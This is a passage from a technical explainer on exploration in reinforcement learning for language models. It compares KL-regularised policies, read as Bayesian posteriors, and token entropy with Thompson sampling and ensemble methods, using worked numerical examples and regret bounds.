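A well-known interpretation of the KL penalty seems to contradict this, because it treats the trained policy as a Bayesian posterior, which ought to reflect uncertainty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that training with the penalty is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r(a)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and their product, rescaled to add up to 1, is both the posterior and the regularised optimum.

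The regularised policy does reflect a kind of uncertainty, but about which answer to give. The construction comes from an older line of work. Levine's widely used tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable, called optimality, to each action and defines its probability of being "yes" as the exponential of the reward. We then assume the variable is "yes" and infer which action was probably taken.

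Applied to the two answers, this is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. A probability cannot exceed 1, so first shift the rewards until the higher one is zero, which changes nothing in the policy. With β = 0.1, A then passes the imaginary test with probability 1 and B with probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Each answer has a prior probability of 0.5. Given a pass, the probability that the answer was B is

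$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.37}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.37} \approx 0.27.$$

One could carry out the procedure literally by drawing answers from the reference policy, discarding B 63% of the time and keeping the rest. B would then make up 27% of the answers kept. The procedure takes the rewards as inputs, so scoring B another thousand times does not narrow the posterior over answers if B's average stays at 0.5, although it would make a belief about B's reward much narrower. A smaller β, which the developer chooses, does narrow the posterior over answers.

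Korbak and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They take the reward model as given, and they argue that the collapse they discuss is separate from the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because even with perfect exploration, maximising reward without a penalty would concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring text. Their Bayesian view explains why the KL term belongs in the objective, and it separates the choice of a target distribution from the problem of reaching it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps and notes that it is mathematically the standard argument for variational inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this type of inference as "computation, not statistical inference". That description is fair because the method uses statistical algorithms without estimating anything from data.

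Taken too literally, the inference view can even make the policy depend on noise rather than ignorance. Levine points out that exact inference is optimistic when an action's outcome is partly random, because it conditions on success, which is more likely when the learner is lucky. The same problem arises in a single step if the score is random. The evidence for B becomes the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its possible scores, and at β = 0.1 a score of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as a score of 0. B then gets 45% if it scores 0 or 1 at random, but about 1% if it always scores 0.5 while A's scores stay random. Yet the 45% is the same after 2 trials as after 1,000, because the chance of a 1 on the next trial is one half in both cases. Levine's remedy is a variational version that does not allow the policy to rely on good luck. For a single answer, this version uses the expected reward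 again, and B returns to 27%.

O'Donoghue and colleagues constructed a small problem to show what goes wrong when someone reads the posterior over actions as a belief about which action is best. Action 1 has a known reward of 1. Action 2 has a fixed reward of either +2 or −2, which the learner considers equally likely and could determine with a single try. All other actions have a known reward slightly below 1. With ten actions, a reward of 0.999 for the others, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the regularised optimum chooses action 2 about once in 200,000 rounds, because its mean reward is 0. It chooses one of the eight actions with reward 0.999 about 89% of the time. Yet the learner believes that actions 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being best, and that the other eight have no chance.

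Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) make both complaints in general terms in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*. They argue that methods of this type underestimate the probability of actions that may be optimal and take actions that cannot be optimal. They acknowledge that popular algorithms based on the inference view work well when efficient exploration is not the bottleneck. The objection is to the word "posterior", which suggests a belief formed from data.

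### What the entropy of a policy measures

A related idea is to use the policy's entropy as a measure of uncertainty, so that a policy counts as more uncertain the more widely it spreads its probability across answers. Entropy is an attractive signal for exploration because it can be computed from probabilities the model already produces, with almost no extra work.

At the regularised optimum, entropy depends on the gaps between mean rewards, on the reference policy and on the coefficients. In the two-answer example, it is 0.58 nats in every row of the table. If both answers were known to score exactly 0.6, it would be 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers, although nothing would be left to learn. A reference policy that gives 99% probability to one of two untested answers has an entropy of 0.06 nats. If the estimates for both answers are equal, training leaves the entropy at that value,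 and the learner looks confident about a choice it has never tested. Since high entropy can come from ties, a large β or a varied reference, and low entropy from a reference that already favours one answer, entropy has no fixed relation to either ignorance or noise in the scores.

Korbak and colleagues mention that the probabilities of larger language models are often well calibrated. This makes sense, because training to predict text rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different objective. It multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by the penalty coefficient, which nobody chose with calibration in mind.

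Even a calibrated probability mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as the coin example showed. The token-level entropy that most methods use also reflects mere differences in wording.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, nevertheless found that token entropy is informative about reasoning. In answers to mathematics problems, entropy was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its own work. It was also higher in sentences unlike anything in the base model's usual output. They therefore add a bonus to each token's advantage,

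$$A_t^{\text{new}} = A_t + \min\!\left(\alpha' H_t,\; \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $\alpha'$ is 0.4 for GRPO and κ is 2. Training treats the bonus as a fixed number, so unlike the usual entropy bonus it does not directly push the policy to spread out. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, the advantages were 1.73 and −0.58. At a token with an entropy of 1 nat, they become 2.13 and −0.29. The update strengthens uncertain steps in correct answers and halves the penalty for uncertain steps in wrong ones.

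The bonus fades as the model becomes more confident, which Cheng and colleagues regard as a benefit, but it fades whether or not the confidence is justified. The cap also ties the bonus to the size of the advantage, so the bonus vanishes on prompts where all answers in a group fail, which are the prompts where the learner most needs to find something new.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, tested how far a model's confidence can be trusted. They took correct and incorrect answers by two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to 20 moderately difficult mathematics problems per model. They picked one high-entropy and one low-entropy stretch of 32 tokens in each answer, and had the model continue 64 times from the point just before each stretch.

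| Original answer | Model | Success when restarted before a low-entropy stretch | Success when restarted before a high-entropy stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Qwen3-4B | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct | Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Incorrect | Qwen3-4B | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Incorrect | Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 15.9% |

In the incorrect answers, the model almost always failed again when it continued from the points where it was most confident, so low entropy there was a sign of a repeated mistake. From high-entropy points, it could still continue in several ways, some of them right. Entropy therefore indicates how much the next attempt will vary, but not whether that variation is desirable, which depends on the outcome.

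Yeo and colleagues base their method, EAPO, on this asymmetry. It gives high-entropy tokens more of the credit in answers with a positive advantage, and low-entropy tokens more of the penalty in answers with a negative advantage. They also prove, for a single update at one position, that a stronger penalty on the sampled token shifts the remaining probability towards alternatives that were already likely. Heavy penalties at uncertain positions would therefore remove the less likely alternatives that exploration needs. On Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 31.0% with EAPO, 24.5% with GRPO and 25.4% with an entropy bonus that ignores the outcome. On a version of the model that had already learned to reason, EAPO's lead over GRPO was only 2 points (72.4% against 70.4%).

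These gains are real, and they do not require entropy to measure ignorance. A method can benefit from identifying where an answer branches without tracking which branches have been tested. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that many studies try to prevent entropy from collapsing, while several others find that lowering it helps. These findings may seem inconsistent because entropy can fall either when a model has settled a question correctly or when it has stopped exploring, and the average over all tokens does not distinguish the two.

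Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Entropy* that entropy cannot separate useful uncertainty from harmful confusion. They instead compare the model's ordinary token probabilities with those it produces when guided by a reference, and use the disagreement to assign credit. As in the Swedish lake experiment, where a larger model stood in for the truth, making the distinction required information from outside the policy.

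### The exact scope of the limitation

It would be wrong to say that a regularised policy cannot represent exploration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every policy with no zero probabilities is the entropy-regularised optimum of some reward function. With a KL penalty, the reward in question is the implicit reward,

$$r_\pi(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

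A policy that chooses B with the probability that B is the better answer gives B 35% after two trials. This is the regularised optimum if A's reward is 0.60 and B's is about 0.54. After 1,000 trials the policy gives B a few chances in a million, which corresponds to a reward of about −0.7 for B. The learner can represent both policies, but a rule that uses only average scores cannot derive both from the data, because B's average is 0.50 in both cases. Menet and colleagues class GRPO as unaware of uncertainty because it fits a single implicit reward function to the scores, rather than a range of plausible ones.

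The proof also concerns the optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. Suppose the two-answer policy has one adjustable logit per answer and follows the exact gradient for ten steps. B's probability falls from 50% to 40% with a learning rate of 1, but only to 49% with a learning rate of 0.1. The policy is still near the reference because training has been short, so the distance it has moved partly reflects how much training took place.

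The trace can be clearer for individual answers. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so in such a simple policy the reward part of an update leaves the logit of every unsampled answer unchanged. Among the sampled answers, common ones gain most, as in the equation of Sinha and colleagues. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) likewise reports that group-based methods such as GRPO give each type of solution total credit in proportion to its frequency in the sample. A rarely sampled solution therefore stays near its reference probability, apart from the effects of normalisation and what the network learns from similar answers.

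An answer's logit is a poor record of how little the policy knows about that answer. The logit may be unchanged because the answer has never been sampled, or because it has been sampled hundreds of times and scored about the same as the rest of its group. How far the logit moves also depends on the learning rate, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which changes the formula but does not restore the missing information. If the estimates stay the same, each replacement multiplies the odds of A against B by $e$, so B's share falls from 27% to 12% and then to 5%. The result depends on the number of replacements and is the same whether an answer has been tried twice or 1,000 times.

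GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another exception, because a group's standard deviation includes noise. In large groups where both answers score 0 or 1 at random, the division roughly doubles the reward difference, and B's probability settles at about 12%. If A always scored 0.6 and B always 0.5, the only variation in the group would be the difference between the two answers. The normalised difference would be so large that B's probability would fall towards zero. GRPO can therefore react to noise, but it rescales the rewards of all answers to a prompt together and does not use earlier trials.

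Developers can also change α and β during training, for example by exploring widely at first and less later. According to Cao and colleagues, a larger entropy coefficient flattens the choice among all actions. Suppose there is a third answer, C, with the same reference probability as the others. B has scored 1 out of 2, and C has scored 500 out of 1,000. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A 58% and B and C 21% each. At β = 1, it gives A 36% and B and C 32% each. B and C have equal probabilities for every pair of coefficients, and therefore under every schedule. Raising β does produce more trials of B, but it adds just as many trials of C, whose success rate is already known with little uncertainty.

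In a language model, nonsense becomes more likely too, and *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the usable range of entropy coefficients can be narrow. In its training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy remained under control with a coefficient of 0.001 but exploded by step 40 with 0.005. A developer could direct exploration towards prompts about which little is known by choosing a different coefficient for each prompt. Within one prompt, however, B can gain on C only if the reward or the coefficient differs between the two answers according to the evidence behind each. Tarbouriech and colleagues vary the coefficient this way, with a separate value for every action in every situation.

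## How Thompson sampling and ensembles use uncertainty

Thompson sampling chooses among answers based on the evidence for each, without a separate coefficient for each answer. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers largely ignored it until two influential articles showed how well it performs in practice.

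### One round of the algorithm

Before each round, the learner holds a posterior over reward functions, where a reward function gives an expected reward for every answer. The round has four steps:

1. The learner draws one reward function at random from the posterior.
2. It gives the answer with the highest reward under that function.
3. It observes the score of that answer.
4. It updates the posterior with Bayes' rule.

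If scores are 0 or 1 and the prior is uniform, the posterior for each answer is a Beta distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Its parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. In the two-answer example, A was accepted in 600 of 1,000 trials, so its posterior is Beta(601, 401), which has a narrow peak at 0.60. B was accepted in 1 of 2 trials, so its posterior is Beta(2, 2), which is wide and centred on 0.5.

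Suppose the learner draws 0.61 for A and 0.72 for B, so it gives answer B. If the grader rejects that answer, the belief about B becomes Beta(2, 3), whose mean is 0.4, and the belief about A does not change.

Because the draws come from the posterior, the chance that B gets the higher draw equals the probability, given the data, that B is the better answer. The same holds for any number of answers:

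$$P(a_t = a \mid D) = P(a^* = a \mid D).$$

A's expected reward is almost certainly close to 0.6, so B's probability is nearly the area under its curve above 0.6:

$$\int_{0.6}^{1} 6p(1-p)\, dp \approx 0.35.$$

Once B has 500 acceptances in 1,000 trials, its curve is as narrow as A's and the two hardly overlap, so B gets the higher draw only a few times in a million.

| What the learner has seen of B | Mean of the belief | B's probability at the regularised optimum (β = 0.1) | B's probability under Thompson sampling |
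|---|---|---|---|
| 1 acceptance in 2 trials | 0.50 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 acceptance in 3 trials | 0.40 | 12% | 18% |
| 2 acceptances in 3 trials | 0.60 | 50% | 52% |
| 500 acceptances in 1,000 trials | 0.50 | 27% | about 0.0003% |

The two methods give similar probabilities in the first three rows because β = 0.1 happens to suit a belief this wide. They differ greatly in the last row, where B is well tested.

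Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimated success rate, would repeat the first action indefinitely. A learner that occasionally picks an action at random would test the second and third equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

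### How noise affects the choice

Noise in the scores matters only because it makes the posterior narrow more slowly. This is easiest to see when the prior and the noise both follow a normal distribution. If the learner's initial belief about an answer's reward has standard deviation $s_0$, and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $n$ scores the belief has standard deviation $s_n$, where

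$$\frac{1}{s_n^2} = \frac{1}{s_0^2} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2}.$$

With a very wide prior, the learner needs about 100 scores to reduce the posterior standard deviation $s_n$ to 0.05 if the noise standard deviation is 0.5, but only about 4 if it is 0.1. The learner therefore tries noisy answers more times before it stops choosing them. It is equally likely to choose either of two answers with the same posterior, however noisy their scores were.

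Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading, in which the learner draws a possible score instead of a possible expected reward. In the two-answer example, such a learner would draw a 0 or a 1 for each answer. With ties broken by a coin flip, it would choose B about 45% of the time, whether it had seen 2 trials or 1,000.

Under the same formula, a learner that assumes a noise level of 0.1 when the true level is 0.5 gives each score the weight that 25 scores should have. The posterior then narrows too early, and exploration stops before the evidence justifies it.

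### Why large networks need an approximation

The Beta example needs only two counts per answer. A linear model, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the answer, needs a mean for each weight and a $d \times d$ covariance matrix. The posterior over a neural network's weights has no closed form. For a network with a billion weights, even a normal approximation with a full covariance matrix would need a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries.

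Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, therefore tested approximations that require only one trained model. One was dropout, which switches off random neurons, so that each pattern of remaining neurons acts as a draw from the posterior. Another was the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. On a content-moderation task, where the learner decides whether to publish a comment, Thompson sampling with each approximation had lower regret than a greedy policy. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, had earlier failed to get useful uncertainty estimates from dropout on a small regression problem. The estimated uncertainty fell almost to zero wherever there was data.

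Osband and colleagues used an ensemble instead. The learner keeps several models that all fit the data reasonably well. In each round, it picks one at random and acts on that model's best answer. This random pick replaces the draw from the posterior. All the models can learn from the resulting score.

The members must disagree to the right extent for this to work. The bootstrap creates disagreement by giving each member its own sample of $n$ draws, with replacement, from the $n$ observations, so some observations appear several times in a member's data and others not at all. Where the data are plentiful and consistent, all the samples lead to similar estimates.

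In reinforcement learning, observations arrive one at a time and nobody knows the final number $n$ in advance, so each new observation gets a random weight for each ensemble member. In an ordinary bootstrap, the number of copies of an observation follows a binomial distribution with $n$ draws and probability $1/n$, which approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as $n$ grows. Each member can therefore draw its weight from this Poisson distribution as soon as the observation arrives. The weight is 0 with probability 37%, 1 with probability 37%, 2 with probability 18%, and 3 or more with probability 8%.

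### Disagreement before there are data

The bootstrap can only resample existing observations. Russo and colleagues write that it grossly underestimates uncertainty in the first rounds. Suppose the grader rejected B in its first two trials. Every resampled version of these trials contains only rejections, so every member estimates B's reward as 0 and none will choose it again, even though B still has about a 6% chance of being better than A under the uniform prior.

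The remedy is to give each member a random starting belief as well. In the normal case, member $k$ draws its own value $\theta_0^k$ from the prior, which has mean $\mu_0$, and adds fresh noise $w_i^k$ to each score $y_i$. The noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the scores. Its estimate is then

$$\theta^k = s_n^2 \left( \frac{\theta_0^k}{s_0^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i + w_i^k}{\sigma^2} \right).$$

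Averaging over the added randomness replaces $\theta_0^k$ with $\mu_0$ and each $w_i^k$ with 0, which leaves the posterior mean. The variance is $s_n^4 \left( 1/s_0^2 + n/\sigma^2 \right)$, which equals $s_n^2$, the posterior variance. For data collected in a fixed order, each member is therefore an exact draw from the posterior. Before any data arrive, the members are spread as widely as the prior, and their starting values matter less as data accumulate.

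Neural networks need a different construction, because randomly initialising the weights does not give direct control over the network's predictions. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the usual one, in which each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the observed scores. It does not make the trainable network cancel the fixed one on answers unlike any in the data, so the members continue to disagree there.

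### A cheaper substitute for many networks

Felicioni and colleagues ruled out ordinary ensembles because training many copies of a language model takes a lot of compute. An epistemic neural network represents an ensemble with one function $f_\theta(x, z)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a random index. How much the prediction varies with $z$ indicates how much it might shift with more data. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is the index of an ensemble member.

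*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) studies a version called the epinet. It adds a small network to a large one:

$$f_\theta(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the large network, $\phi(x)$ are features from inside it, and $\sigma$ is the small network, which includes a fixed random part like the one in a random prior function. To act, the learner draws an index $z$ and takes the action with the highest predicted reward for that index. In bandit problems generated by a random neural network, the epinet outperformed large ensembles while using a small fraction of the computation. These problems were small, based on networks with two layers of 50 units.

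The same work explains why an approximation must get the relations between predictions right as well as each prediction on its own. Suppose there are 100 actions. The learner knows that each of the first 99 gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The last gives either always 0 or always 1, and the learner considers the two cases equally likely. To the learner, every action has a 50% chance of giving 1 on its next trial, so single predictions do not distinguish the last action from the rest. Predictions for two trials do distinguish it, because two rewards from the last action must be equal, while those from any other action differ half the time.

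Thompson sampling uses this difference. It draws either 0 or 1 as the last action's expected reward and 0.5 for the others, so it tries the last action with probability one half in each round and learns that action's expected reward after one try. Its total expected regret is 0.5, regardless of the number of actions. A learner with only single predictions has to choose at random and takes about 100 rounds on average to reach the last action.

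### How many members an ensemble needs

Theorists have studied this question mostly for linear bandits, where exact Thompson sampling is feasible and serves as a benchmark. With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, its regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round falls towards zero as $T$ grows.

Ensembles are harder to analyse than Thompson sampling because their members keep the same randomness across rounds, whereas Thompson sampling draws fresh randomness in each round. The members' random differences influence which actions the learner takes, and the resulting data then shape all the members. Each member is an exact posterior draw if the order of actions is fixed in advance, but here the order depends on the members themselves. The first proof, from 2017, did not address part of this problem. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, by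 Qin, Wen and colleagues, points out that the proof compared the ensemble with Thompson sampling choices based on the ensemble's own history, not with Thompson sampling run from the start.

Their own bound for $M$ members and $K$ actions has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \iota \sqrt{d\,T\,H(A^*)} + \eta\, T \sqrt{\frac{K \log(6TM)}{M}}.$$

The factors $\iota$ and $\eta$ depend on the prior and the noise, and $H(A^*)$ is the entropy of the initial belief about which action is best. The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second comes from using a finite ensemble, and for a fixed $M$ it grows at least in proportion to $T$. Keeping it as small as the first term requires about $KT/d$ members. With 100 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100,000 members.

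In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) reduce the required ensemble size to the order of $d \log T$, regardless of the number of actions, and prove that the ensemble then matches Thompson sampling's $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ regret bound. Their proof shows that, with enough members, a constant fraction are always optimistic, meaning they overestimate the best available reward. This keeps the learner from overlooking a good action.

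Janz and colleagues also prove that an ensemble can be too small. Suppose the possible actions are all vectors of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each member's highest-scoring action points in the same direction as its weights, and training moves the weights only along directions the learner has already tried, so the ensemble can never leave the space spanned by its random starting weights. With $d/2$ members or fewer, at least half of the dimensions remain unexplored. For some reward functions, the learner then loses an average of at least a quarter of a point per round, with probability at least one half.

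Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, get more out of each member. An ordinary ensemble of $M$ models offers only $M$ different draws. Ensemble++ keeps one average estimate $\mu$ and a matrix $A$ with $M$ columns, and combines the columns at random:

$$\theta = \mu + A\zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_M).$$

Each new random vector $\zeta$ gives a new reward function. If $M$ is of order $d \log T$, then with high probability the variance of these draws stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times the correct posterior variance, in every direction and throughout training. The regret then has the same order as that of Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

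In a test with 50 features and 10,000 actions, Ensemble++ with $M = 8$ nearly matched Thompson sampling and used half the computation of ordinary ensemble sampling. The smallest sufficient $M$ grew in proportion to the number of features and hardly depended on the number of actions. The result at $M = 8$ is consistent with the lower bound of Janz and colleagues, which concerns the worst case for ordinary ensembles. With a finite set of random actions, the learner's choices also give it some information about directions outside the ensemble's space.

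*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) gives the most recent improvement. Its algorithm keeps all the data but gives the members new random differences whenever the accumulated information has grown substantially, for example when it has more than doubled in some direction. The proof then only has to control the ensemble between these refreshes, and the required ensemble size falls to the order of $d \log d + d \log\log T$. The last column of the table applies each formula to 100 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constant factors.

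| Analysis | Order of ensemble size | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | $KT/d$ | 100,000 |
| Janz and colleagues | $d \log T$ | 92 |
| Li and colleagues (Ensemble++) | $d \log T$ | 92 |
| Hwang and Oh | $d \log d + d \log\log T$ | 45 |

The theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least $2000\, d \log(T/\delta)$ ensemble members, where $\delta$ controls the probability that the guarantee fails. For the example with $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 276,000 members. Because the constants are so large, the theory is more useful for showing how the ensemble size should grow than for choosing it.

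None of these theorems covers a language model whose features change during training. Even if the network were frozen and its 4,096 final-layer features treated as fixed, $d \log T$ for 100,000 rounds would be about 47,000, and an ensemble of that many copies of the network would be far too large. Li and colleagues also tested a neural version of Ensemble++ that has no regret guarantee. With GPT-2, a small language model, as the base network, it outperformed an earlier ensemble method by 5% at deciding which comments to publish.

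### Too few members, or members that agree

A small ensemble may have no member that prefers an uncertain answer. After 1 acceptance in 2 trials of B, each ideal member prefers B with probability 35%, so the chance that no member prefers it is about 27% with three members and 1.3% with ten. When no member prefers B, the learner doesn't try it again until new data on other answers change a member's preference. In a bandit simulation with a small neural network, Russo and colleagues found that 30 members performed very well. Smaller ensembles behaved more greedily, which can help over short periods but risks settling on an inferior action.

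Adding members does not help if they all make the same mistake. To save computation, Osband and colleagues gave ten members a shared network and separate final layers, called heads. All the heads use the same features, which the researchers acknowledge lowers diversity. If those features do not distinguish two answers, no head can assign them different rewards, and the ensemble's agreement wrongly suggests there is nothing to learn.

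Sharing did little harm in their experiments on 49 Atari video games. The ensemble reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than the standard method, which explores by occasionally acting at random. It took less than 20% more computing time than that method. The ensemble worked about equally well when all heads trained on exactly the same data, so in these games random initialisation alone made the heads different enough.

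This success may not carry over to language models. Osband and colleagues suggest that their heads stayed different because each one learned partly from its own predictions of future rewards, so small initial differences could grow. They note that in a bandit, all members fit the same data, and they caution that random initialisation will not be enough in every setting. Language-model training in its usual bandit form does not use such predictions, so an ensemble there depends more on bootstrapped data and random priors.

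### Why one draw must last for a whole answer

In the bandit view, the learner draws one reward function per answer. Because a language model writes token by token, the learner could instead pick a new ensemble member for each token, but this would remove much of the exploration.

Suppose half of an ensemble's members favour an untested method that requires 20 unusual choices in a row. If the learner keeps one member for the whole answer, it tries the method half the time. If it picks a new member at every choice, and the other half would abandon the method each time, it completes the method with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million answers. Most of its attempts would combine pieces of two different methods.

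Russo and colleagues describe the same problem in a chain of positions. The learner starts in the middle and knows that a reward lies at one of the two ends, $N$ steps away. A learner that draws a hypothesis and keeps it for the whole episode walks straight to one end and finds out where the reward is in its first episode. A learner that draws a new hypothesis at every step moves left and right at random and needs about $2^N$ episodes to reach the reward.

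Osband and colleagues confirmed this on similar chains with neural networks. Their method picked one head at the start of each episode and followed it throughout, and its learning time grew only moderately as the chains became longer. A version with the same architecture that picked a new head at every step failed on long chains, as did one that followed the majority vote of the heads. For a language model that calls tools over several turns, the equivalent is to keep one head for the whole episode, because an experiment that starts with one tool call may produce a reward only several calls later.

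## When ignoring uncertainty is costly and when it is not

Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation depends on how much a learner loses by acting on average scores alone. The loss is enormous in some very small problems, but in other settings such a learner does as well as Thompson sampling or better.

### One unknown action

O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the regret of several agents on their problem with one unknown action. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, the other $N-2$ known actions give slightly less, and the unknown action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time.

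The Bayes-optimal agent, which plans ahead to minimise expected regret, tries action 2 in the first round. If the reward is 2, it has lost nothing. If the reward is −2, it has lost 3 compared with action 1 and never takes action 2 again. Its expected regret is therefore 1.5. Compared with always taking action 1 over $L$ rounds, trying action 2 gains $L$ in the good case and loses 3 in the bad case, so it is worthwhile whenever there are more than three rounds to play.

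Thompson sampling draws one of the two cases at random in each round until it has tried action 2. If action 2 is good, the agent plays action 1 once on average before switching, for an expected regret of 1. If action 2 is bad, the agent tries it once, for a regret of 3. The overall expected regret is 2, only 0.5 above the optimum, and it does not depend on the number of actions.

Soft Q-learning, an entropy-regularised method, follows the regularised optimum for its estimated rewards, so it rarely picks action 2, whose estimate is 0. A larger entropy coefficient makes action 2 more likely only by spreading probability over all the actions. Even with an unlimited coefficient, the agent picks action 2 once in $N$ rounds on average, and its regret grows in proportion to $N$. With a coefficient of 0.1, the first try of action 2 takes about $22{,}000 \times (N-1)$ rounds on average. The table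 shows the expected regret through that first try.

| Agent | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 | 2 |
| Soft Q-learning, unlimited coefficient | 6 | 51 |
| Soft Q-learning, coefficient 0.1 | about 98,000 | about 1.1 million |

K-learning, a related method that does include uncertainty, has a regret of at most 2.2.

### A reward at the end of a long path

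A second test by O'Donoghue and colleagues, DeepSea, requires many correct choices in a row. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an $N \times N$ grid, and at each step it drops one row and moves one column left or right. It receives a small penalty for moving right and none for moving left. The only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step.

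As in the earlier chain of positions, an agent that moves at random needs about $2^N$ episodes to reach the reward, or roughly 1,000 for $N = 10$ and a billion for $N = 30$. The small penalty for moving right makes this worse for an agent that trusts its estimates, because until it has found the reward, it will estimate from all its data that moving left is better.

O'Donoghue and colleagues plotted the number of episodes each method needed, with a line at $2^N$ for comparison. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced exact calculation with small neural networks and approximated the posterior with an ensemble of 20 networks and random prior functions.

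DeepSea is designed to make the reward hard to find. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute the popularity of entropy-regularised methods mainly to their strong results on problems where exploration is not the bottleneck.

### Why one temperature for all arms is not enough

A coefficient that falls over time might seem to avoid these losses. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, studied such schedules for Boltzmann exploration, which chooses arm $i$ in round $t$ with probability

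$$p_{t,i} \propto \exp(\eta_t\, \hat\mu_{t,i}),$$

where $\hat\mu_{t,i}$ is the arm's average score so far. This is the regularised optimum for the average scores with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1/\eta_t$. The number $\eta_t$ is an inverse temperature, so raising it makes the choice less random.

If $\eta_t$ rises too slowly, the learner keeps choosing the worse arm even after the data show which arm is better. In the two-answer example with rewards of 0.60 and 0.50, a constant β of 0.1 keeps the probability of the worse answer at 27%, which loses 0.027 of expected reward per round. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, the worse arm's probability is about $e^{-\eta_t \Delta}$. Regret can stay within the best achievable order, $(\log T)/\Delta$, only if this probability shrinks about as fast as $1/t$, so $\eta_t$ must grow at least like $(\log t)/\Delta$, even if the learner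 is given both means exactly.

If $\eta_t$ rises too quickly, one unlucky score can end exploration. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a better arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once, and 40% of the time the better arm gives 0, which leaves its average at 0. With $\eta_t = 3 \log t$, the learner then tries it again in round $t$ with probability $1/(1+t^{1.5})$. These probabilities add up to only about 1.2 from the third round on, and the learner has about a 29% chance of never trying the better arm again. In roughly 12% of all runs, the learner therefore loses an average of 0.1 reward per round forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$.

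The same thing happens with any fixed schedule that eventually exceeds $c \log t$ for some $c$ above 2. Starting later makes the failure less likely but does not rule it out. When the gap $\Delta$ is below one half, $(\log t)/\Delta$ is larger than $2 \log t$, so a schedule that grows fast enough for the learner to stop choosing the worse arm can also make it abandon the better one.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues summarise this as a failure of every monotone schedule, but they also give a schedule that works. It holds $\eta_t$ at 1 for the first $16eK(\log T)/\Delta^2$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of arms, and then switches to $\log(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$. They call it non-monotone, although as written it never decreases. It avoids the problem because the switching time depends on the gap $\Delta$ and the total number of rounds $T$, which a learner rarely knows. It is also slow. With two arms,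 a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner would choose almost evenly between the arms for the first 120,000 rounds.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the failure to ignoring uncertainty. They remedy it by giving each arm its own temperature, based on how often the learner has tried that arm.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in video games

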